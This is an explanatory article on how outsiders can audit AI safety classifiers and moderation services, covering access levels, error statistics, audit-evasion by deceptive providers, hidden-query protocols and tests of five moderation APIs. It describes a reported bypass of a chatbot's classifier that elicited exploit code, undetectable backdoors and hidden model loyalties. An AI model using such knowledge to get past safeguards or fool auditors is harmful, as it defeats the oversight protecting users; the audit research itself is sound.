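# Can outsiders audit a lab's safety classifiers and guardrails without being able to retrain them?

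## Safety classifiers and the kinds of access an outsider can have

A guardrail is a filter that can block or change what goes into or comes out of an AI model. Most guardrails contain at least one safety classifier, a model that judges whether a text or image breaks a written policy. Chatbot companies use these classifiers to stop requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and social platforms use similar ones to check what their members post. The company that owns a classifier picks its training data, decides how strict it should be, and can retrain it by using new data to change its weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour). Regulators, academic researchers and customers usually have none of these powers. They can still test the guardrail, but how much they learn depends on what they can see of it.

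### How a guardrail works

When someone types a question into a chatbot, a classifier may score it before it reaches the main model. The score is commonly a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for text that is more likely to break the policy. If the score is below a threshold, the question goes through to the main model. If it is above, the system may refuse to answer, send the question to a more accurate classifier or a human reviewer, or hand it to a less capable model. A classifier may also score the main model's answer.

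Some products check both the question and the answer because each check catches different things. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made with the chip company NVIDIA (which makes several of the classifiers compared), gives a reason for each. Blocking a bad question early saves the cost of running the main model. Checking the answer catches harmful output from innocent-looking requests, such as an indecent picture that an image generator produces from a harmless prompt.

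*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter that Anthropic built for its Claude models. The classifier scores each answer as Claude writes it, always together with the question, since coded language can look harmless on its own. To save computing power, a small classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic in one version, to a classifier roughly three times as large. Because a flag at the first stage leads to a second look rather than a refusal, the engineers could set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of the attacks they had on file. They set the second threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A later version flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial that ran alongside the product, compared with 0.38% for the company's previous generation.

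The engineers set that second threshold according to how many refusals were tolerable. The number of harmful requests that score below it then depends on how good the classifier is, and the engineers had to pay people to attack the system to find that out. An outsider who gets a harmful request through also can't tell why it passed. The classifier may have given it a low score, which is a fault in the model, or the score may have been fairly high but still below the threshold the owner chose.

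Owners also choose to block some requests that are probably harmless. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had added a "safety margin", meaning that the classifiers block some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get past. An auditor who counts every blocked harmless request as a malfunction would therefore include some that Anthropic meant to block.

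### What the outsider meets

A moderation API is a safety classifier that its owner runs as an online service. Users send in text and get scores back, but they don't get the model itself. OpenAI offers a free one that takes text or images and returns an overall flag, along with a yes or no and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories, such as hate and self-harm. It doesn't return the thresholds for flagging, but a tester can narrow them down by comparing the scores of flagged and unflagged texts. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, so an app may use thresholds that its developer chose. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that rules built on its scores may need recalibrating. Test results may therefore be out of date within months, unless the owner offers version pinning, which keeps a named version available unchanged.

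This worry doesn't apply to open-weight classifiers, because anyone can download the weights and keep them. Artificial Analysis timed Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and several others on machines it rented or owned, and had to use the owner's service only for OpenAI's classifier. Testers can run as many texts as their hardware allows and can look inside the model, but the maker usually doesn't release the training data. Results from a downloaded classifier apply to a product only if the product runs the same version with the same threshold (and the same policy, since some newer classifiers take their policy from a prompt).

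Outsiders learn least from a filter built into a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, software that calls Claude receives a refusal signal when a classifier stops an answer, with a policy category and a one-sentence explanation. It receives no score. When Claude itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, so a tester using this interface can tell the filter's refusals from the model's. In a chat window that shows only a polite apology, the two look the same. A filter may also weaken an answer without blocking it. *Behold Mythos!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, describes Fable 5 as degrading its responses to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Testers can count refusals, but to notice a degraded answer they need to know how good the full answer would have been.

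### Counting the errors

A filter's false negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Many benchmarks report the complements of these rates, which are recall (the share of harmful items caught) and specificity (the share of harmless items let through). Raising the threshold for flagging lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, so each rate is hard to interpret without the other.

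Researchers often compare classifiers by their AUC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calculating AUC requires the classifier's scores. A tester who sees only refusals can learn the two error rates at the threshold the owner chose, but can't work out how they would change at a stricter or looser one.

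Error rates that sound low can still produce mostly wrong flags. Take 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. With a false negative rate of 10%, the filter catches 900 of them and misses 100. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages. That makes 10,890 flags, of which 900 are right: about 8%. Statisticians call this share the precision, and in general

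precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR],

where p is the share of messages that are harmful, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. For half the flags to be right in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

Precision depends on p, so precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision in use. Two of the public test sets that Artificial Analysis used show how large the gap can be. ToxicChat consists of real prompts to a chatbot demonstration, about 7% of them toxic. XSTest has 450 hand-written prompts, 200 unsafe and 250 safe, and the safe ones contain words that often appear in unsafe requests. A filter with the example's error rates would perform as follows.

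| Material | Share harmful | Harmful items caught, per 10,000 | Harmless items flagged, per 10,000 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example's traffic | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| ToxicChat | about 7% | 630 | 93 | 87% |
| XSTest | 44% | 4,000 | 56 | 99% |

The F1 score, a popular measure that averages precision and recall, has the same problem. Artificial Analysis uses it for its headline ranking. The example's filter would score 0.89 on ToxicChat and 0.15 on the million messages. The two error rates carry over better from a test to real traffic, provided that the test material resembles that traffic. But calculating how many people are wrongly blocked also requires the share of harmful messages, and usually only the owner has the logs needed to estimate it.

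Misses are much harder to study than wrong flags. An auditor with access to the 10,890 flagged messages could read a few hundred and get a fair estimate of how many were flagged correctly. The 100 missed messages are among 989,110 that passed, so an auditor reading passed messages at random would have to read about 9,900 to expect to find one. Outsiders without logs have to supply their own harmful examples, and any false negative rate they publish applies to those examples. If they use a harness (software that runs the test), the rate also depends on the judge, the model or person that decides which answers count as refusals.

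Owners' published figures supply only some of the missing information. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which summarizes performance across thresholds. The results range from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment, so the classifier performs much better on some categories than others. But the figures come from public test data as of the model's release in September 2024, and the document omits the error rates at the threshold in use, which someone whose message was blocked would want to know.

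### Levels of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts auditors' access into black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box. Grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both. Outside-the-box access concerns the material around the model and can come with any of the other three. The scheme covers whole AI systems, but it fits a safety classifier well.

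**Black-box access** is the ability to send inputs and see outputs. It is enough to learn whether a filter works worse on unfamiliar material, such as a dialect or language its builders neglected. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists tests for distribution shift among those that need only queries. A lab can make black-box access more useful, without giving access to the model's internals, by letting testers turn the classifiers off, an option included in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). By sending the same prompts with the filter on and off, a tester can see how much of the protection comes from the filter and how much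 from the main model's own training.

**Grey-box access** adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as probabilities or some activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an output). For guardrails, Charnock and colleagues include the responses of the input and output classifiers, which let an auditor learn which stage blocked a request or let it through. By this standard, a moderation API that returns scores gives slightly more than black-box access.

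**White-box access** gives an auditor the weights, the architecture and all the activations. The auditor can then calculate how strongly each word pushed a score up or down and find out, for example, whether the name of an ethnic group raises the score of an otherwise friendly sentence. An auditor who can only send queries can get hints of this by swapping one word at a time. However, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that explanations based on queries alone are often misleading, because they don't reliably separate the features that caused a decision from those that merely accompany it. They also acknowledge that white-box methods are limited because researchers are still working out how to interpret the inside of large models.

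Casper and colleagues introduced the term **outside-the-box access**, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests. An auditor can use the labelling instructions and information about who did the labelling to find where a bias came from, which can't be established through queries alone. Thresholds and internal error rates also fit this category. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure, from least to most: a list of the safeguards in place, thresholds and internal error rates, and direct access to the classifiers and their training data.

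**Fine-tuning access** lets an auditor train the finished model further on new examples. The three schemes classify it differently. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box, and Brundage and colleagues as outside-the-box. Charnock and colleagues count training on one's own data as grey-box, but changing the mathematical objective of the training as white-box. It makes sense to treat fine-tuning separately because a lab can offer it through an online service without sharing the weights, which lets an auditor change a model without seeing inside it. With fine-tuning access to a classifier, an auditor can test whether a few hundred or a few thousand new examples would remove an error, and whether the repair would create new ones.

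Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough for an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum that an informative audit requires, while Casper and colleagues argue that it is insufficient. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that third parties mostly worked with black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. Government institutes in the United States and Britain and a few non-profit groups had obtained somewhat more access. Even auditors who only queried models faced low rate limits and unannounced changes to the models during testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

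### Measuring, explaining and correcting

Casper and colleagues observe that queries can show that a problem exists but give little help in diagnosing or fixing it. An outsider may therefore succeed at one task and fail at the next, so it helps to ask separately whether the outsider can measure the filter's errors, trace them to a cause (the threshold, the policy, the training data or something inside the model), and correct them.

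Retraining is the most thorough correction, but it requires examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless under the right policy, sometimes in large numbers. For an earlier version of its moderation model, OpenAI generated 69,000 artificial sentences in which a remark such as "[subject] is selfish" was about either a group of people or an object like a black blanket. Adding them raised the precision-recall figure for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 but only partly reduced the bias. Retraining also requires computing power, expertise, and either the weights or a fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that work, which is why they want auditors to receive the developer's own code.

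Finally, outsiders need the lab's permission, which it has a reason to withhold. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model and probe its classifiers learns how to get around them, and Charnock and colleagues warn that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. They think time-limited accounts, audit trails and testing on the lab's own servers can contain most of the risk.

Some corrections need no retraining. A developer who uses a moderation API can apply a stricter or looser threshold to the scores. Someone with an open-weight classifier can also fine-tune it, if the licence allows. The user of a chatbot with a built-in filter can rephrase the question, switch to another product, or report the problem and wait for the owner to fix it.

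The dispute over Fable 5 showed the owner's role in setting a classifier's limits. Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Amazon's researchers had shown that the filter could fail, but how serious the failure was depended on where Anthropic had set the limits. Anthropic replied that the technique had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and that weaker models could do the same work. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both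 the old and new safeguards. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic will decide how many of these false alarms to accept.

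## What can be proved from queries alone

An outsider with black-box access can prove a lot with a few thousand queries if the test items resemble the material the outsider cares about and the provider treats the tester like any other user.

### Random samples and an honest provider

If a filter catches every one of n harmful messages that an auditor draws at random from some population, its true false negative rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no miss is (1 − p)^n. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 messages without a miss put the rate below 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. A single miss among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%.

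Auditors often want to compare two groups, for example to learn whether a filter wrongly flags harmless posts more often in one dialect than in another. The usual formula for the number of harmless posts needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates, 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 430 posts per group. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. At rates as low as the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's newer classifier flagged in its trial, telling 0.05% from 0.1% would take about 47,000.

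The legal weight of a clean run depends on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, treats an audit as a hypothesis test in which the starting hypothesis serves as a legal presumption. Suppose a law allows a miss rate of 0.1%. If the law presumes that a filter complies, 500 clean results don't rebut the presumption, although they are compatible with a miss rate of 0.6%, and the provider gains nothing by allowing more queries. If the law presumes that the filter fails, the provider needs about 3,000 clean results to rebut the presumption, so it has a reason to allow that many queries.

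These calculations give an average over the population the auditor sampled. An auditor who tests only English posts doesn't learn how the filter handles posts in Amharic, where it may miss far more. The average is also a poor guide to how the filter performs against attackers, because they don't pick their requests at random. Suppose a filter lets through a trick that appears in 1 of every 100,000 harmful messages. A random sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including it, but someone who discovers the trick can use it every time and tell others. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system behaves unless the auditor adds assumptions. Random sampling from a fixed population is one such assumption, and an attacker breaks it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a dishonest provider could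 build in a hidden trigger that an auditor can't detect with queries, given standard cryptographic assumptions.

### A provider that changes its model after the audit

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a provider that answers every audit query truthfully, passes the audit, and then swaps in another model. The new model has to give the same answers to the audit queries, since the auditor could send them again, but it can behave differently on any other query.

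They measured fairness by demographic parity, which compares the share of positive decisions (here, flags) in two groups. The gap between those shares can run from −1 to 1, so an auditor who knows nothing faces a range of width 2. If the provider's type of model can fit any pattern of answers at all, the audit narrows that range to

2 − (share of group A's possible inputs queried + share of group B's).

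An auditor who queries 10% of the inputs in each group is left with a range of 1.8. The formula for this range includes only the number of queries in each group. Under this assumption, the answer to one query doesn't constrain the answer to any other, so carefully chosen queries do no better than the same number of random queries in each group. The researchers extend the argument to models that can match any answers on the audit set while following a different rule elsewhere with few errors. They think large modern models fit this description.

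A model flexible enough to allow a swap might be less accurate, which would discourage providers from trying one. The researchers tested four families of fairly simple models, with 500 settings in all, on data about students, criminal defendants and adults' incomes. Within each family, they compared the accuracy of the best setting with that of the setting that left the auditor most uncertain. The loss was below 1%, except for two families on the smallest dataset, which covered 395 students. This is the accuracy lost by choosing a type of model that makes a swap possible. The experiments didn't measure the accuracy of an unfair model after a swap, and they included nothing like a classifier built on a large language model. On the two larger datasets, the settings that an honest provider would choose for accuracy were easy to audit.

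The replacement only has to match the old queries, so an auditor who returns with a fresh random sample can detect the change. Fresh sampling is also sensible with honest providers, because they often update their models without notice.

### A provider that recognises the auditor

A provider that can tell which queries come from the auditor can look better in the audit without changing its model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library. Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, then repeatedly run the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators saw a cleaner library, and Meta avoided the expense of verifying advertisers systematically.

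The number of answers a provider must falsify to pass a fairness audit turns out to be small. Let d be the gap between two groups' flag rates in the audit set and ε the largest gap the auditor will tolerate. In a group of 500 posts, changing one answer moves that group's rate by 1/500 and leaves the other group's rate alone. In general, one false answer narrows the gap by at most 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. The provider must therefore falsify at least

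m = (d − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose an auditor tests a filter on 500 posts in each of two dialects and tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points between their flag rates. The filter flags 75 posts in the first dialect (15%) and 25 in the second (5%). The formula gives a minimum of (0.10 − 0.05) × 500 = 25 false answers, or 2.5% of the 1,000 answers. The provider can pass the audit with exactly that many by reporting 25 of the 75 flagged posts as not flagged, which lowers the first rate to 10%. If only 100 of the 1,000 posts were in the first dialect and the flag rates were the same, five false answers would be enough.

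An auditor can fight back by hiding check questions among the others. These are posts for which the auditor already knows how the filter treats ordinary users, perhaps because a colleague submitted them from a private account. If the provider falsifies m of its n answers at random, each check has a chance of m/n of being among them, and k checks expose the provider with probability

1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

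If 25 of 1,000 answers are false, the chance of finding at least one with 50 checks is 1 − 0.975^50, or about 72%. With five checks, it is only 12%. If the provider can recognize one check in five and does not falsify those answers, the chance with 50 checks falls to about 64%.

A real provider would choose which answers to falsify, and the auditor can use this. In the example, the provider changes only flagged posts in the first dialect. If ten of the auditor's checks are among those 75 posts, those checks will expose the provider about 99% of the time. The provider could respond by inventing extra flags in the second dialect, which also narrows the gap, so the auditor needs checks in both dialects.

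An auditor without answers from private accounts can only compare the provider's answers with human labels. This test is much weaker because honest classifiers also make mistakes, so the auditor has to decide how many disagreements to accept. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a provider can always defeat the test if it knows the auditor's standard, for instance because the labelled data are public. The provider only has to find a set of answers that is both fair enough and accurate enough to pass. At least one such set must exist, because otherwise the auditor's standard would rule out every fair model. An auditor therefore can't rely on public test sets such as ToxicChat to catch a provider that is determined to cheat.

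Private labels help, but in experiments on celebrity photographs and US census records, a provider could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Raising the number of audit items from 100 to 5,000 prevented this in only one of four setups, in which the model had to decide whether a person was smiling. That task is easy, so the auditor could treat even a little inaccuracy as suspicious. People disagree much more about what counts as harassment or hate speech, so an auditor of a safety classifier would probably have to accept more disagreement between the classifier and the private labels.

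### Hiding the questions

The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues proposes a protocol, R²esPIR, that stops the provider from learning which answers the auditor reads. The two sides agree on a large candidate set, say 10,000 posts. The provider runs all of them through its filter and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which commits the provider to its answers without revealing them. The auditor then picks 1,000 posts at random and fetches only those answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading a database entry without the database's owner learning which one. In outline, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the wanted position and a 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies its table of answers by this list, which it cannot decrypt, and the auditor decrypts the result to get the answer it wanted.

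The provider now has to spread its false answers over all 10,000 posts. It also has to allow for luck, since the gap in the auditor's sample will differ somewhat from the gap in the candidate set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sample averages, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the difference stays below

γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min).

A provider that reduces the gap in the candidate set to ε − γ will therefore pass with at least that probability. By the same counting argument, reducing the gap this far takes at least (d − ε + γ) × N_min false answers, where d is now the initial gap in the candidate set and N_min is the size of the smaller group there.

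In the example, with 5,000 posts per dialect and a provider that wants a 95% chance of passing, γ is about 13 points. That exceeds the 5-point tolerance, so the provider can't reach the target. It can at most remove the gap, which takes 0.10 × 5,000 = 500 false answers, or 5% of the total. Fifty check questions would then expose it 92% of the time, compared with 72% in an ordinary audit.

That comparison makes the protocol look better than it is, because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. The theorem gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass, but the provider may need fewer. A standard normal approximation suggests that about 370 false answers would give a 95% chance of passing, and 50 checks would catch at least one of them about 85% of the time. A provider willing to accept a 50% chance of passing would need only 250, or 2.5% of the answers. That is the same share as in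 the ordinary audit, so the checks would be no more likely to catch the provider.

The paper's experiments have the same weakness. By the researchers' figures, γ was larger than the tolerance in all seven setups, so they assumed that the provider would erase its gap entirely. On that assumption, the protocol often nearly doubled the chance of detection. For a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with race as the protected attribute, 50 checks caught the provider 90% of the time, up from 68%. On HateDay, a collection of posts from one day on Twitter and the closest of the datasets to content moderation, detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. The original gap there was 0.8 points and the smaller language group made up 8% of the posts, so the provider had to change very few answers.

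Fetching an answer takes little computing time. After setup, it took about a millisecond from a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and less than four seconds from an 8-gibibyte table. Labelling the candidate set should also be easy for a company that already filters millions of posts.

The protocol depends more on institutions, because a regulator must be able to make the provider take part and the two sides must agree on a candidate set that resembles real traffic. The digest stops the provider from changing its answers later, but it doesn't prove that the answers came from the filter applied to users, so the auditor still needs check questions. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove facts about a model without revealing it, may offer stronger guarantees, though Godinot and colleagues warn that they can require much more computing.

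### What carries over to safety filters

All these results come from fairness audits, and most concern demographic parity, which compares how often different groups are flagged, regardless of whether the flags are correct. An auditor of a safety filter, however, usually wants to know about its errors.

The counting argument applies directly to safety filters. If a filter misses 50 of 500 harmful prompts, its provider can lower the measured miss rate from 10% to 5% by falsifying 25 answers. Godinot and colleagues also adapt their theorem to differences between groups in the share of harmful items caught. That version counts only harmful items towards group sizes, so a test set with few of them is easy to manipulate.

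Check questions work for safety filters only if the auditor gets the answers from ordinary accounts. A provider that hides a gap in flag rates may have to give some wrong answers, which human labels can expose. But a provider that hides its filter's errors will report missed harmful prompts as blocked and wrongly flagged harmless posts as passed, and both answers match the human labels. These false answers make the filter look more accurate, so the auditor can detect them only by comparing them with what other users receive.

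That comparison is fairly easy with a moderation API, because an auditor can open a second account. It is harder with a chatbot, because the main model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and a filter on its answers may block one and pass the next. A single mismatch then proves little, so the auditor has to repeat each prompt and compare block rates.

R²esPIR also requires a list of inputs fixed in advance. It is suitable for measuring error rates, but it doesn't work for a tester who attacks a filter by adjusting each prompt in response to the last refusal.

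### Formal certification

Sampling tests individual inputs, while formal certification aims to prove that a classifier flags every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tried. Such regions are hard to define for text. For an image, the region can be all the images whose pixels differ slightly from it, but changing one word in a sentence can reverse its meaning. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Beyond Red-Teaming* by defining their regions inside the model.

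The classifiers they study turn a text into a list of numbers, x₁ to x_d, and then calculate a weighted sum,

z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b.

The sigmoid, a fixed S-shaped function, converts z into a score between 0 and 1 that always rises with z. The researchers run known harmful prompts through the model, record the list of numbers for each and draw a box around the resulting points, rotated to fit tightly. The lowest score in the box must be at a corner, which they find by taking the smallest allowed value wherever the weight is positive and the largest wherever it is negative. If that corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box.

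For example, suppose there are two numbers with weights 2 and −1, b is 0, and the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first direction and from 0 to 1 in the second. The worst corner is (1, 1), where z = 1 and the score is 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags every point in the box. This includes any prompt an attacker writes, however strange it looks, if its numbers fall inside the box.

The researchers trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew boxes around 10,000 toxic statements. All three failed, both with one large box and with several smaller ones. This was partly because the classifiers already missed some of the statements used to draw the boxes, giving them scores as low as 0.002. A box that contains a missed statement will fail, and an auditor could have found those misses by running the statements through the classifier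 and reading the scores.

The failure does show how little a small test can establish. The Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful items in its evaluation set, but the researchers had chosen its threshold using that same set. Even with a threshold fixed beforehand, catching all 100 would only put the miss rate below 3%.

A successful certificate for the Llama classifier would have covered few new toxic statements. When the researchers built a single box from 9,900 toxic statements and tested it on 100 others, only 23% fell inside.

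In a probabilistic version, they fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful points and calculated how much of each lay above the threshold. The result was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its figure to 100%, but the classifier then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test items, up from 6. These percentages describe the fitted distributions and can differ from the results of ordinary tests. BERT separated harmful from harmless items much better than GPT-2, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.82, but received the worse certificate at the original threshold.

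The method requires the numbers in the model's last layer, the weights of the final sum, and the threshold. Outsiders can get the first two only from an open-weight classifier of the right design. The certificate covers only the final step of the calculation, so it doesn't guarantee that the earlier layers will place a disguised request inside the box, and attackers specialise in disguising requests. Kinds of harm absent from the sample, such as weapons or self-harm in this case, get no certificate. When a box fails, the researchers can't translate the failing point back into text, so the developer doesn't get a new training example.

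### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access because it shows how the finished system behaves. Models trained on the same data or with the same procedure can behave very differently, so an auditor who sees only the data or procedure can't tell what the product will do. Queries also let the auditor try situations that haven't yet arisen and use the same test on systems with different designs, without requiring the provider to hand over its code or data. For example, the 3/n bound from the sampling results holds for any filter, regardless of its design.

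Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice is too strong, because it holds only if the provider is honest. They contrast AI systems with human recruiters, who can misreport their preferences when an auditor is watching. But a provider can also falsify its system's answers, and in the example above it needed to falsify only 25. Near the end of the paper, they list protection against manipulation as future work.

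Casper and colleagues anticipate this problem, noting that developers who know the tests can adjust the system's answers to them. They also make a good case that access to the weights helps an auditor find attacks. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would lower a classifier's score, while one with only queries has to search by trial and error. They also object that black-box testers can't study a filter separately from the rest of the system. This is true of many chatbots, but not of a moderation API or a chatbot whose filter the lab lets testers switch off.

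Casper and colleagues also argue that looking inside a model can provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get from queries. For example, an auditor may worry that a chatbot flatters users according to their politics. Finding nothing in the model's internal activity that distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones would be better evidence against this fault than any number of neutral answers. Such evidence is still hard to get for safety classifiers, as the attempt at certification shows.

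Black-box access is enough to estimate an honest provider's average error rates on a stated population. It can't show that a filter will withstand attackers or rule out deception by a provider with a reason to cheat. Casper and colleagues are right that a rigorous audit of those matters needs more than black-box access.

More access doesn't automatically lead to better findings, however. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent tried to identify behaviours that researchers had hidden in language models. Tools for inspecting the models' internals raised its average success rate from 40% to 47% on one group of models, and the best query-only tools raised it further. But in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), queries revealed nothing about a model's hidden allegiance until the auditors knew whom it favoured. Both experiments tested language models that produce text, so they are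 only indirect evidence about classifiers.

An auditor can miss some kinds of manipulation even when the provider discloses a lot. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes editing a model's weights by hand from training many models and presenting the one that looks best. An auditor with the training data and code can catch the hand edits but not the selection, because rerunning the code on the same data reproduces the chosen model, and the provider can keep quiet about the rejected ones. A provider could also give an auditor the weights of one model while running another, so even an auditor with white-box access has to compare the answers of the model it was given with those that ordinary users receive.

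## Query tests of five commercial moderation services

Moderation APIs are among the easiest filters for outsiders to test, because anyone with an account can query them. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) report sending more than five million queries to five of them in 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation API and Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. They tested how the services handle hateful and harmless English-language speech about eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people.

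Query limits slowed the work. OpenAI accepted 25 queries a second, but Perspective and Microsoft's free tier accepted one. At that speed a million queries take nearly 12 days, and one experiment queried Perspective and Microsoft continuously for two weeks. Perspective and OpenAI were free, but Microsoft charged $0.40 per thousand calls, or $400 for a million, and the researchers report that such costs limited their samples.

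The tests used four public collections of texts that people had already labelled hateful or harmless. Civil Comments contains comments averaging 48 words, and HateXplain contains short posts. The hate in both is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains real posts that imply stereotypes, and ToxiGen contains partly machine-written sentences that express prejudice without slurs. One ToxiGen sentence links people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

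The services score different categories. OpenAI has "hate", for instance, while Perspective has "identity attack". For each service, the researchers picked the categories that best matched a collection's labels and took the highest score among them.

### Error rates on four collections

Each cell below gives the share of harmless texts flagged, followed by the share of hateful texts missed, in per cent.

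| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | see below |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

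Four of the services had usable figures for ToxiGen, and all four missed more hate in the two collections of implicit hate than in either collection of explicit hate. All five services flagged more than 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain.

The error rates published for OpenAI on ToxiGen can't be right. When a collection is half hateful and half harmless, as the researchers say ToxiGen is, accuracy equals 100% minus the average of the two error rates. The figures for the other four services fit this formula. Google's error rates, for example, average 37.3%, and its reported accuracy is 62.7%. OpenAI's rates of 5.6% and 33.2% would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the reported figure is 70.3%. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer's *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier workshop version of the audit, gives rates of 33.2% and 56.0%, which would make the accuracy 55.4%. A false positive rate of 3.3%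 and a miss rate of 56.0% would fit the reported accuracy, so someone may have misplaced a decimal point. In that case, OpenAI missed more than half of the hateful sentences, a larger share than Amazon missed.

The best results in the table come from Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published. Perspective's AUC there was 0.972, in line with the 0.97 to 0.99 that Jigsaw reports from its own tests, but on the other three collections it was between 0.70 and 0.83. Amazon scored 0.974 on Civil Comments, and Hartmann and colleagues suspected in the workshop version that Amazon had trained on this public data. If so, the score is weak evidence of how Amazon's service handles new comments. An outsider would need to see Amazon's training data to check whether it did.

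The researchers also calculated results for each group using pinned AUC, a variant of AUC in which half the texts concern the group and half come from the whole collection. The services generally did best on texts about women and worse on those about LGBTQIA+, disabled and Jewish people. Google's pinned AUC on ToxiGen was 0.49 for texts about Jews and 0.41 for texts about disabled people, no better than random scoring. Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jews. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flagged sentences were harmless.

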